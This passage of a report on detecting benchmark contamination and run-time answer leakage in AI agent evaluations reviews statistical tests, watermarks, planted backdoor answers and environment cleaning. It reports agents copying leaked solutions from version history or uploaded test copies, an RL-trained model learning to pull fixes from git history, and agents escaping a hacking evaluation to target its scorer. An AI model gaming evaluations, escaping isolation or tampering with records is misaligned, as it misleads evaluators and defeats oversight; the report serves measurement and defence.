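3. Count the shuffles with a higher log-probability than the published order. Call this number *b*.
4. Calculate *p* = (*b* + 1) / (*r* + 1).

For an unexposed model, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among itself and *r* random shuffles. It comes first by luck once in *r* + 1 tests on average, so *p* can't go below 1/(*r* + 1). With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.01, even if the published order is a billion times more probable than the runner-up. To reach one in a million, the evaluator would need 999,999 shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole suite for each one.

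A second version avoids this floor by using the size of the difference as well as the rank. The evaluator divides the suite into *k* groups of neighbouring tasks and shuffles only within each group. For group *i*, she calculates

*s*ᵢ = log *P*(published order) − average log *P*(shuffled orders)

and then tests whether the average of these differences is above zero:

*t* = mean(*s*) / (standard deviation(*s*) / √*k*)

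If 50 groups have an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, *t* is 3.5, which an unexposed model would reach about once in 2,000 tests.

Oren and colleagues planted ten tests of 500 to 1,533 questions in the training text of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Copies of each test | Tests planted | *p* from 100 whole-suite shuffles | *p* from the grouped version |
|---|---|---|---|
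| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 (the floor) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01 (the floor) | too small for the software to record |

In further runs, detection began to work at around four copies of the test set in the training data. Tests of four public models on eight benchmarks found little evidence of contamination. The lowest *p*-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a science test. In about 30 checks, chance alone would produce at least one value that low roughly 3% of the time.

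To run the test, an evaluator needs the model's log-probabilities for text that she supplies, but not the model's weights or training data. She therefore can't run it on a service that returns only written answers.

The test also works poorly for agent suites, because their published order often isn't arbitrary. A list of SWE-bench tasks sorted by identifier puts the pull request numbers in ascending order, and any model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected a similar problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They ask benchmark builders to shuffle the examples before release and to say they have done so.

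Even with a shuffled suite, a test based on task order works only if the model was trained on the tasks in that order. If each task has its own directory, a crawler may turn the suite into hundreds of separate documents, and a developer who fine-tunes on the tasks will probably shuffle them. The model could then have memorized every solution without learning which task follows which. It would also miss the order if its training data contained only 30 of the 100 tasks, scattered across forum posts, or paraphrases of all of them.

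### Membership inference and its main flaw

Membership inference tests texts individually, so their order doesn't matter. The simplest method calculates the probability the model assigns to a text and treats a high value as a sign that the model was trained on it. But predictable text also gets a high value, so other methods try to correct for this. One of them, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few improbable words.

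Researchers usually report a detector's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Measuring a detector's AUC requires texts that the model did not train on, and these often differ from the training texts in other ways. WikiMIA, a popular test of such detectors, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts ("members") and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. It beat every published detector on that test, so a good score on WikiMIA may only mean that a detector can tell old articles from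 new ones.

An evaluator who compares old bug reports with recent ones has the same problem, because a report from 2019 mentions different software versions from one written this year. Matching the dates may not be enough. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that small differences in how people collect the two groups can make them distinguishable, and that groups which look alike on average can still differ in their outliers. In one case, researchers removed from the non-members anything that overlapped with the training data. This changed the non-members enough that a word-counting classifier could tell them from members with an AUC of 86% on some of the data.

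*CheckMIABench* avoids the flaw by using open models whose developers saved copies partway through training and published the order of the training data. Text from just before and just after a saved copy comes from the same shuffled pool, but the copy has trained only on the earlier text. Word-counting classifiers scored about 50%, or chance, at telling the two groups apart, as they should. Six published detectors also scored near chance, with AUCs between 49% and 51% on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

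*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for weak results like these. Models are usually trained on each text in a huge dataset only about once, so a single text leaves little trace, and texts outside the dataset share many phrases with those inside it. A popular agent suite should be easier to detect, since copies of it may appear many times in the training data. Earlier work found that detectors could do better on code from GitHub. Another team recently got detection to work on ordinary training text by training many comparison models, which costs far more than most evaluators can afford.

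### Looking inside the model

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's internal states instead of its final probabilities. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the detector estimates after each one how probable each digit from 0 to 9 would be as the start of the answer. On remembered maths problems, the model tends to settle on a digit in earlier layers, and a small neural network learns to recognise this. The table gives the range across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

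| Version of the question | Contaminated questions flagged | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88–96% | 6–15% |
| Reworded | 56–93% | 2–13% |
| Slightly edited | 52–64% | 2–14% |
| Translated into French | 20–78% | 2–10% |

These rates may be inflated for the same reason that WikiMIA was too easy. The contaminated questions came from older competitions and a standard maths test, while the clean ones came from other benchmarks that He and colleagues treat as newer than the models. The network could have learned to tell the sources apart, especially if their answers tend to start with different digits.

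A second experiment ran the detector on the same questions before and after the model trained on them. The detector flagged 2% of the questions before training. After 32 passes through them, the model could reproduce 79% of the texts exactly, but the detector flagged only 45%. The detector also needs the model's weights, and it would need to be redesigned for agent tasks, whose answers aren't numbers.

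### How reinforcement learning hides the evidence

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six maths and science tests, paired with worked answers from a stronger model. They then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on unrelated questions.

Before the reinforcement learning, the best of ten detectors had an average AUC of 89%, and the simple method based on probability had 75%. Afterwards these fell to 80% and 61%. After a longer run of 156 steps, the simple method performed close to chance. The leak still raised the model's score on the six tests, which was 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages without the leak.

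The cause seems to be clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. When Wang and colleagues switched clipping off, the simple detector's AUC fell by 2 points instead of 14. They argue that clipped training makes the model more confident in its correct answers to unfamiliar questions, until those answers look like its answers to leaked questions. A developer could therefore erase the evidence unintentionally through ordinary training.

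Detection was even harder when the leak came at the end of training. The researchers fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the test questions with worked solutions, and its average score rose from 48% to 60%. The detector that had reached 89% in the first experiment reached only 61%. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen, so it is unclear how much of the gain was real learning.

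A benchmark can also leak during reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) that this training rewards a correct result and never directly teaches the model to reproduce a particular text. Detectors that look for unusually probable text therefore do little better than guessing.

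Their own method, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem, shows it that solution, and asks for a different one. For each token of both answers it records the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write next. The score is

score = cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences × (shorter length / longer length)

A high score means that the model followed much the same path even when told to change it, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it was trained on that problem. They report AUC improvements of up to 30% over earlier detectors, but some of their tests were tiny. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, and they trained on half of them. With 15 questions in each group, a detector that only guesses has an AUC of 50%, give or take about 21 points.

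Like Song's repeated sessions, the method can flag a repair as memorized when it is just the only sensible one. It also needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which a company may not provide.

### Marks planted before release

An evaluator can watermark her suite before publishing it, so that training on it is easier to detect later. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword each question while favouring certain tokens, which readers don't notice. A secret key and the previous two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red", and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

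To test a suspect model, the evaluator feeds it the reworded questions and records its most probable next token at each position. If the model never trained on them, about half of these predictions should be green. With *S* green predictions out of *N*, the *p*-value is the chance of getting at least *S* heads in *N* fair coin tosses. In one contaminated model, only 53% of 47,000 predictions were green, but that is about 13 standard errors above half, which is too far to attribute to luck.

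Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on watermarked versions of three benchmarks. With 16 copies of each benchmark in the training data, accuracy rose by 18 to 25 points and the statistical evidence of training was overwhelming. With four copies, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points, and *p* was about 0.000002 for the largest benchmark, 0.001 for the next and 0.06 for the smallest. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that the watermark test did not detect training on four copies when the watermark was weaker.

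An agent suite offers less text to mark. If the evaluator reworded her 100 complaints, at 119 tokens each, she would have about 11,900 predictions to test. If 53% were green, *p* would be about 3 in 100 billion, but if 51% were, it would be about 0.015. She couldn't watermark the calendar library, because other people wrote it and code leaves little freedom in the choice of tokens. Sander and colleagues also warn that a developer can escape detection by training only on the answers, with the questions as context. This can also keep a model from learning a canary. She would therefore need to mark the solutions too, perhaps in their comments. The test also loses power if the suspect model and the rewording model tokenize text differently.

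Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, plant wrong answers instead. They add a distinctive phrase to some multiple-choice questions and mark one randomly chosen option as correct whenever that phrase appears. A model that trains on the published file learns the connection, which security researchers call a backdoor. In one trial, a Llama model chose the planted option on 9% of these questions before training on the file and on 97.5% after a single pass through it.

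One backdoor isn't enough, because a clean model that always picks A when unsure has a one in ten chance of matching a random choice among ten options. Cheng and colleagues use several phrases, each with its own random option. For each phrase, they check whether the model's most common answer is the planted one. With *B* phrases and *K* options, the chance that a clean model matches at least *m* of them is

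*P* = Σ C(*B*, *i*) (1/*K*)^*i* (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B*−*i*), for *i* from *m* to *B*

With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model matches seven or more about 7 times in 10 million. All five deliberately contaminated models matched at least seven, and their clean versions matched at most one. The calculation holds for any clean model, however it tends to answer, because the randomness comes from the evaluator's choices. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models.

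For an agent suite, the planted answer has to be an arbitrary choice within a working solution. The evaluator could write decoy tasks that ask the agent to put the fix in a new file but don't name the file. For each trigger phrase, she would pick one of ten file names at random and use it in the reference solutions. The tests would accept any name. An agent that hadn't seen those solutions would match her choice for a given phrase at most one time in ten.

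The decoys would be expensive. If they made up a tenth of a suite the size of DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, there would be 11 decoys, or about three for each of four phrases. A clean agent would match all four phrases at most once in 10,000 tests, but three examples may be too few for a contaminated agent to learn the connection. Cheng and colleagues found that small tests generally work better with fewer backdoors.

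This design would also miss some of the leaks that matter most for agents. A model trained on other agents' transcripts would learn the file names those agents chose, not the planted one. A model trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning wouldn't learn the planted name either if the tests accept any name. The evaluator could instead publish decoy tests that accept only the planted name, and leave the decoys out of the reported score so that agents that never trained on them aren't penalized. *DyePack* covers only multiple-choice questions and short written replies, so nobody knows yet how well any of this would work on agents.

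### When is a gap between public and private scores significant?

If an evaluator has a private split, she can simply compare scores. The first check is whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. With *n*₁ public tasks, *n*₂ private tasks and a success rate of *p* on both, the 95% margin on the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public and 276 commercial tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √[0.25 × (1/731 + 1/276)], or about 7 percentage points. The last column below shows how much of the public set would have to leak to produce a gap that large, if a model completes 90% of leaked tasks and 50% of the rest.

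| Public tasks | Private tasks | 95% margin | Leaked share that gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 731 | 858 | 5 points | 12% |
| 731 | 276 | 7 points | 17% |
| 170 | 30 | 19 points | 49% |

With 170 public and 30 private tasks, almost half of the public set could leak before the expected gap between public and private scores reached the margin needed for significance. Even then, because of random variation, the observed gap would be significant only about half the time.

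Scale ran four models with the same software on both sets. Only one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was within the 7-point margin, with a gap of 4.8 points.

The formula treats every task as independent, which makes the margin too small. The commercial tasks come from only 18 codebases and the public ones from 11, and an agent that struggles with one task in a codebase will probably struggle with others. If we assume a modest correlation of 0.1 within each codebase, the commercial and public sets carry about as much information as 113 and 97 independent tasks, and the margin doubles to about 14 points. Only GPT-5.4's gap, at 15.7 points, would still be significant.

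A significant gap makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the private tasks could still be harder. Comparing models helps a little, because subtracting one model's gap from another's cancels any effect of difficulty that is the same for both. GPT-5.4's gap was 10.9 points larger than Claude Opus 4.6's, with a margin of error of about 10 points. But these two models had the most different gaps of the four, and allowing for all six possible pairs raises the margin to about 13 points. The difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had more exposure to the public tasks.

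The best remedy is to write all the tasks first and then choose at random which to publish, ideally assigning each codebase entirely to the public or private set so that public tasks don't reveal private ones. Any difference in difficulty between the sets is then due to chance, which the margin of error covers if it accounts for tasks being grouped by codebase. Scale couldn't do this with its commercial set because it chose that code for being private.

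| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering test | Log-probabilities for supplied text | The model trained on the tasks in their published order, if that order was random | Many exact copies in that order are unlikely; shuffled, partial or reworded exposure is still possible |
| Membership inference | Log-probabilities, and comparable text that the model hasn't seen | Possible exposure, but only if a classifier that never consults the model can't separate the two groups | Very little, especially after reinforcement learning |
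| LogitTrace | Model weights | The model settles on its answer unusually early, as it would with a remembered one | Little, since it can miss half of the questions a model trained on |
| Self-Critique | Probabilities for every possible next token | The model keeps to one way of solving the task, perhaps because it trained on it | Little, because the tests so far are small |
| Watermarked text | The most probable next token at each position, the secret key and a compatible tokeniser | The model trained on the marked wording | The suite may be too small, the copies too few, or the training limited to answers |
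| Backdoor answers | Only the model's answers | The model trained on the planted answers, with a known false-alarm rate | The model may have learned from transcripts or from copies without the decoys |
| Public–private gap | Scores on both sets | Exposure, tuning or a difference in difficulty; only the first two if the split was random | Any leak was too small to detect with this many tasks, or affected both sets |

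## Answers that agents find during the evaluation

Run-time solution leakage can raise a score even if the model never trained on the task. An evaluator can easily leave an answer in the environment by accident. If she downloads the calendar library and restores the version from before the repair, the project's version history, which records every change to its code, may still contain the nine lines of the repair.

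The tests for training contamination can't detect this, because the answer is in the environment or on the web and not in the model.

### Why each run has to be checked

Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of leakage is specific to a run. An agent may look up the answer in one run and work it out in the next, and a newer model may look in places where older models never did.

Evaluators may also set up the same suite differently without knowing it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this only by reading the transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly recommend either setting.

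Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to attach the contamination record to each reported score instead of to the suite, and to allow "unknown" as an entry.

### What CAISI found in its transcripts

In November 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts it had collected for other purposes. It used an AI tool to search them for signs of cheating, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

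In Cybench, the answer to each hacking puzzle is a secret string. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using a walkthrough or answer from the web, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models. Each model also made one attempt at each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3 twice read a newer version of the library that contained the fix. CAISI found no such case for GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

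Hamin and Edelman report in their CAISI summary that these cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified ones. Both percentages are averages across models, including some that never succeeded this way. For o3 alone, the SWE-bench Verified rate was 2 in 498, or 0.4%.

The percentages are also lower bounds. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and people checked only the cases it flagged. Some help is also hard to classify. On some tasks, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the version history. None was the official fix, but one changed the tests for the bug it was working on, which a reviewer who counts only copied fixes would ignore.

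The models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so. The low rates therefore partly reflect how often these attempts failed, and they are a poor guide to models released since.

### Search agents that found the answer sheet

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

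| Test | Questions or attempts per agent | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA | 1,792 (each question four times) | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In one transcript, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and submitted the one from the copy.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 points in one case and 20 in the other. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is only about half a point, because the contaminated questions make up 3.4% of it.

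The detector was crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it flagged any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", so it would have flagged a dataset with "athletes" in its address. It would also have missed a copy under another name or on another site, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the full extent of the problem.

Limiting the search to pages from before each test's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. This suggests that later pages had helped, perhaps because they copied or discussed the questions. But newer pages can also contain legitimate information, and the date filter relied on labels that some pages lack.

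The 3% figure shouldn't be applied to other companies' agents. Those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Fixes left in the version history

For coding agents, the version history has been a larger source of leaked answers. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, researchers at Amazon Web Services found that the public environments for SWE-bench Pro contained later changes to the code, and they measured how removing those changes affected scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes the same experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the software that built the environments had cleaned the history of only the Python projects.

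| Suite | Model | Fall after removing later history |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (731 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 points |

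Qwen's score fell by six tasks, which could be chance. But none of the eight models tested on SWE-bench Multilingual scored higher after the cleaning, and if only chance were involved, a few of them normally would have.

The leak also distorts comparisons, because some models use it more than others. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.5 points with the later history in place and by 6 points without it. Other models' scores hardly changed. Opus's score fell by 6.9 points when the history was removed, which is more than the 4.8-point gap between its public and commercial scores on Scale's leaderboards. If its public run there had the same leak, the leak could account for the whole gap. This is only a possibility, because Scale used different agent software.

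Training can teach a model to look for such leaks. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes one of its reinforcement learning runs in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Over one weekend, the model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The staff became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks didn't make the same jump, and they found that the agent was taking reference solutions from the version history. A smaller jump, or one on every benchmark at once, might not have attracted attention.

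### How much a found answer adds

An agent that looks up an answer might have solved the task anyway. If it passes a share *r* of all tasks by looking up the answer, and would have passed a share *s* of those without it, then

excess score = *r*(1 − *s*)

Transcript review can estimate *r*, but estimating *s* requires running the tasks again without the leak.

Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that agents answer by searching the web. The model's system card originally reported 86.81% for a setup in which one agent delegates the research to several others. In March 2026, an improved detector flagged 11 correct answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the agents still got 8 right. Here *r* is 11/1,266, or 0.87%, and *s* is 8/11, so the excess is 0.24 points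 and the corrected score is 86.57%.

With only 11 questions, *s* could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 94%. It also depends on the model. When Anthropic made the same correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 flagged answers stayed correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Much larger claims about leaked answers need the same adjustment. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI agent reviewed transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. In Amazon's runs with the later history in place, this model scored 68%. If the same share applied there, *r* would be about 43%, and the excess could be anything from zero to 43 points. If *s* were 70%, it would be 13 points.

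Jain reports that Opus's score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, so the earlier score was evidently inflated. Cursor has its own competing model, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit.

### Cleaning the environment

The simplest remedy is to delete the version history and start a new one that contains only the faulty code. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) does this for its security tasks. CAIS does something similar for SWE-bench Pro but moves the original history to a hidden folder and restores it for grading. An agent that searched the whole disk might still find it, so it would be safer to keep the history off the machine until the agent has finished. CAIS warns that more capable models may get around its fixes.

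Deleting the history makes the task less realistic. A maintainer working on the calendar bug would probably look up when someone last changed the faulty calculation and why. Some tasks, such as finding the change that introduced a fault, make no sense without a history. For these tasks, *SWE-Time* (2026) keeps the history up to a cutoff date chosen for each task and removes everything after it. This takes more work, but the agent can still do what a maintainer would have done on that date.

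Changes made before the task can contain answers too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that if a bug has come back after an earlier repair, the history may already show how to fix it. An agent can fairly use that history by CAISI's standard of what would be available in the realistic setting, even though it looks like a leak. A real maintainer could read the earlier repair, so an evaluator who removes it is measuring a harder job than the one she describes.

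Checking the history alone can also miss answers. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

### Restricting the network

An agent can find the fix in the repository's history or by downloading the current version of the library, so the evaluator has to both remove the fix from the history and cut off network access.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. The agents had mostly used the internet to install software packages, so evaluators who disconnect them should install any packages they might need beforehand. Working offline can also cut agents off from part of the task. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some bug reports link to other reports or to images, which an agent without web access can't open. The paper bans web access anyway, on the grounds that the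 risk of leaks is more important.

Security work depends more on outside information. CAISI saw agents consult software documentation and a public database of factored numbers, as a human competitor might. For these evaluations, CAISI lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites. An agent that needs a site missing from the list will look less capable than it is.

A blocklist has the opposite weakness, since it allows every site that nobody thought to block. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses, but agents can still reach other sites that carry the same code. Anthropic has little alternative to a blocklist on BrowseComp, because the task is to search the web. It can block a leaked copy only after someone has found it, and blocking a whole site also removes any legitimate sources there.

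Isolation can fail altogether. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that OpenAI first described the agents as reaching an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that they were targeting the scorer.

### Telling the agent not to look

An evaluator can leave the network on but forbid the agent to look up solutions. This preserves the most realism, but Angulo and colleagues don't count it as a control, because the result would then be valid only if the system being tested obeyed. CAISI recommends both setting clear rules and enforcing them.

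If a rule on what agents may look up is too broad, one model may follow it while another does not, and their scores will then differ for reasons other than ability. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up "additional vulnerability details". Its new ones allow agents to download and inspect the target's source code, as human researchers do, but not to look up analyses of the flaw or working attacks. Better rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

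### Reviewing transcripts and correcting scores

Transcript review doesn't restrict the agent, so the evaluator can keep the task realistic and deal with leaks afterwards. CAISI's AI reviewers flagged too much at first, such as every internet search, so it used human checks to refine the criteria. It combines the verdicts of several reviewers and gives each reviewer the reference solution to help it recognise shortcuts.

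A simpler method is to search transcripts for particular commands. When two common commands for reading the version history can't be disabled in advance, *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* counts any success as a failure if the transcript contains either one. This check is easy to run and consistent, but it penalises an agent that only read old changes, and it misses one that reached the fix some other way.

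Once a reviewer has confirmed that an agent looked up answers, the evaluator has to decide what to do with those results. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by looking up the answer, and would have passed 7 of those 10 without looking it up.

| Treatment of the 10 tasks | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 60% |
| Mark them as failures | 50% |
| Discard them | 50 of 90, or 56% |
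| Remove the leak and rerun them | 57% on average |

Marking these tasks as failures assumes the agent could have solved none of them. Anthropic did this with three more answers from a single-agent version of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The same treatment would have reduced the multi-agent score to 85.94% instead of 86.57%. Discarding the tasks can make the score too low or too high. If agents mostly look up answers when they are stuck, discarding removes hard tasks and makes the score too high.

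A rerun comes closest to what the evaluator wants to know, but it costs more. The agent may also find another copy of the answer, so she has to review the new transcripts too.

Each correction also depends on the detector. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist, had a Claude model review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. A better detector later found three more cases that this review had missed, which lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Angulo and colleagues add that if an agent may have broken out of its environment, the transcript can't establish that it stayed inside, because the agent could have altered the transcript. The evaluator then needs monitoring that the agent can't reach.

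## How contamination raises or hides measured autonomy

METR's time horizon, the best-known summary of measured autonomy, depends heavily on a few long tasks. If some of those tasks leak, the horizon can double. Faulty tests, over-cautious exclusions and a shortage of hard tasks can lower it and hide an agent's real ability.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

For the original version of the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran agents about eight times on each of 170 tasks. The tasks take people between a second and 30 hours, and skilled people had done most of them against the clock. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

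*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time *t* doubles.

Suppose an agent with a slope of 0.6 passes 30% of eight-hour tasks. The log-odds of 30% are ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.847. Dividing by 0.6 gives −1.412, so eight hours is 1.412 doublings longer than the agent's horizon. The horizon is therefore 8 / 2^1.412, or about 3.0 hours.

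If a quarter of the eight-hour tasks have leaked and the agent passes 90% of those, its pass rate rises to 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%, which has log-odds of −0.201. At the same slope, eight-hour tasks are 0.334 doublings beyond the horizon, so the horizon is about 6.3 hours. The 15-point error in the pass rate more than doubles the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this leak would look like seven or eight months of progress.

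A slope of 0.6 is realistic for the models in that paper. It puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Some newer models have flatter curves. The figures METR has published for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.4. With that slope, the same leak would almost triple the horizon.

METR fits the slope and the horizon together, so a leak of only the long tasks also flattens the curve. The table shows this for a suite with two task lengths.

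| | One-hour tasks passed | Eight-hour tasks passed | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 72% | 30% | 0.60 | 3.0 hours | 36 minutes |
| A quarter of the eight-hour tasks leaked | 72% | 45% | 0.38 | 5.6 hours | 27 minutes |

The leak raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon, although the agent hasn't become any less reliable on short tasks.

Evaluators can't detect a leak from the shape of the curve, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty for other reasons. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would always pass memorised tasks, but also tasks that happen to suit it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026)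 makes the related point that when an agent attempts each task only once, evaluators can't separate changes in its risk of failure during a task from differences between the tasks.

### METR's results without its public tasks

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR recalculated its horizons using only private tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks, and the statements and solutions of 34 of them (15%) are public. These 34 are one of the 66 very short tasks called SWAA, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, and all five RE-Bench tasks, which are research engineering problems rated at eight hours each. METR asks people not to train on the public tasks.

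Removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, sometimes upwards. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Many recent models also had somewhat lower 80% horizons without the public tasks.

To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model didn't always pass.

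| Task | Suite | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `which_does_worse` | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| `symbolic_regression` | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| `nanogpt_chat_rl` | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| `rust_codecontests_inference` | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| `small_scaling_law` | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| `fix_embedding` | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

Almost all of the difference comes from four RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. In these tasks, the agent has to optimise something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore thinks the successes are legitimate and that the fall shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

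That is probably right. RE-Bench has been public since 2024, so Opus 4.5 also had the chance to learn it, yet it failed most of its attempts at these four tasks. A large fall is also unsurprising because only 31 tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and RE-Bench supplies five of them. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks. Judging by their names, each RE-Bench task is its own family, so it counts about 4.5 times as much as a task from a family of twenty.

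Anthropic's denial covers the tasks themselves but doesn't rule out practice on similar optimisation problems, which could have produced the strength that METR describes. METR could also check how unusual the fall is by repeatedly removing 34 random tasks with the same mix of lengths. If the horizon often drops by 40%, the fall can be explained without assuming that it happened because the tasks were public.

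METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was already very wide, running from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and the private-only figure is well inside it. Human completion times add further error, because some of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably take less time than recorded. When METR also corrected for this, the private-only horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR warns readers not to put much weight on that number.

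### How private are the private tasks?

HCAST's developers gave each task a privacy label. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) explains the four main labels, and Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's lead author, replied with the number of tasks under each.

| Label | Meaning | Tasks in the 2025 suite |
|---|---|---|
| `fully_private` | Only METR has seen and used the task | 32 |
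| `public_problem` | The task is online but the solution isn't | 22 |
| `public_solution` | The task and its solution are both online | 17 |
| `easy_to_memorize` | The solution is online and looks especially easy for a model to memorise | 18 |

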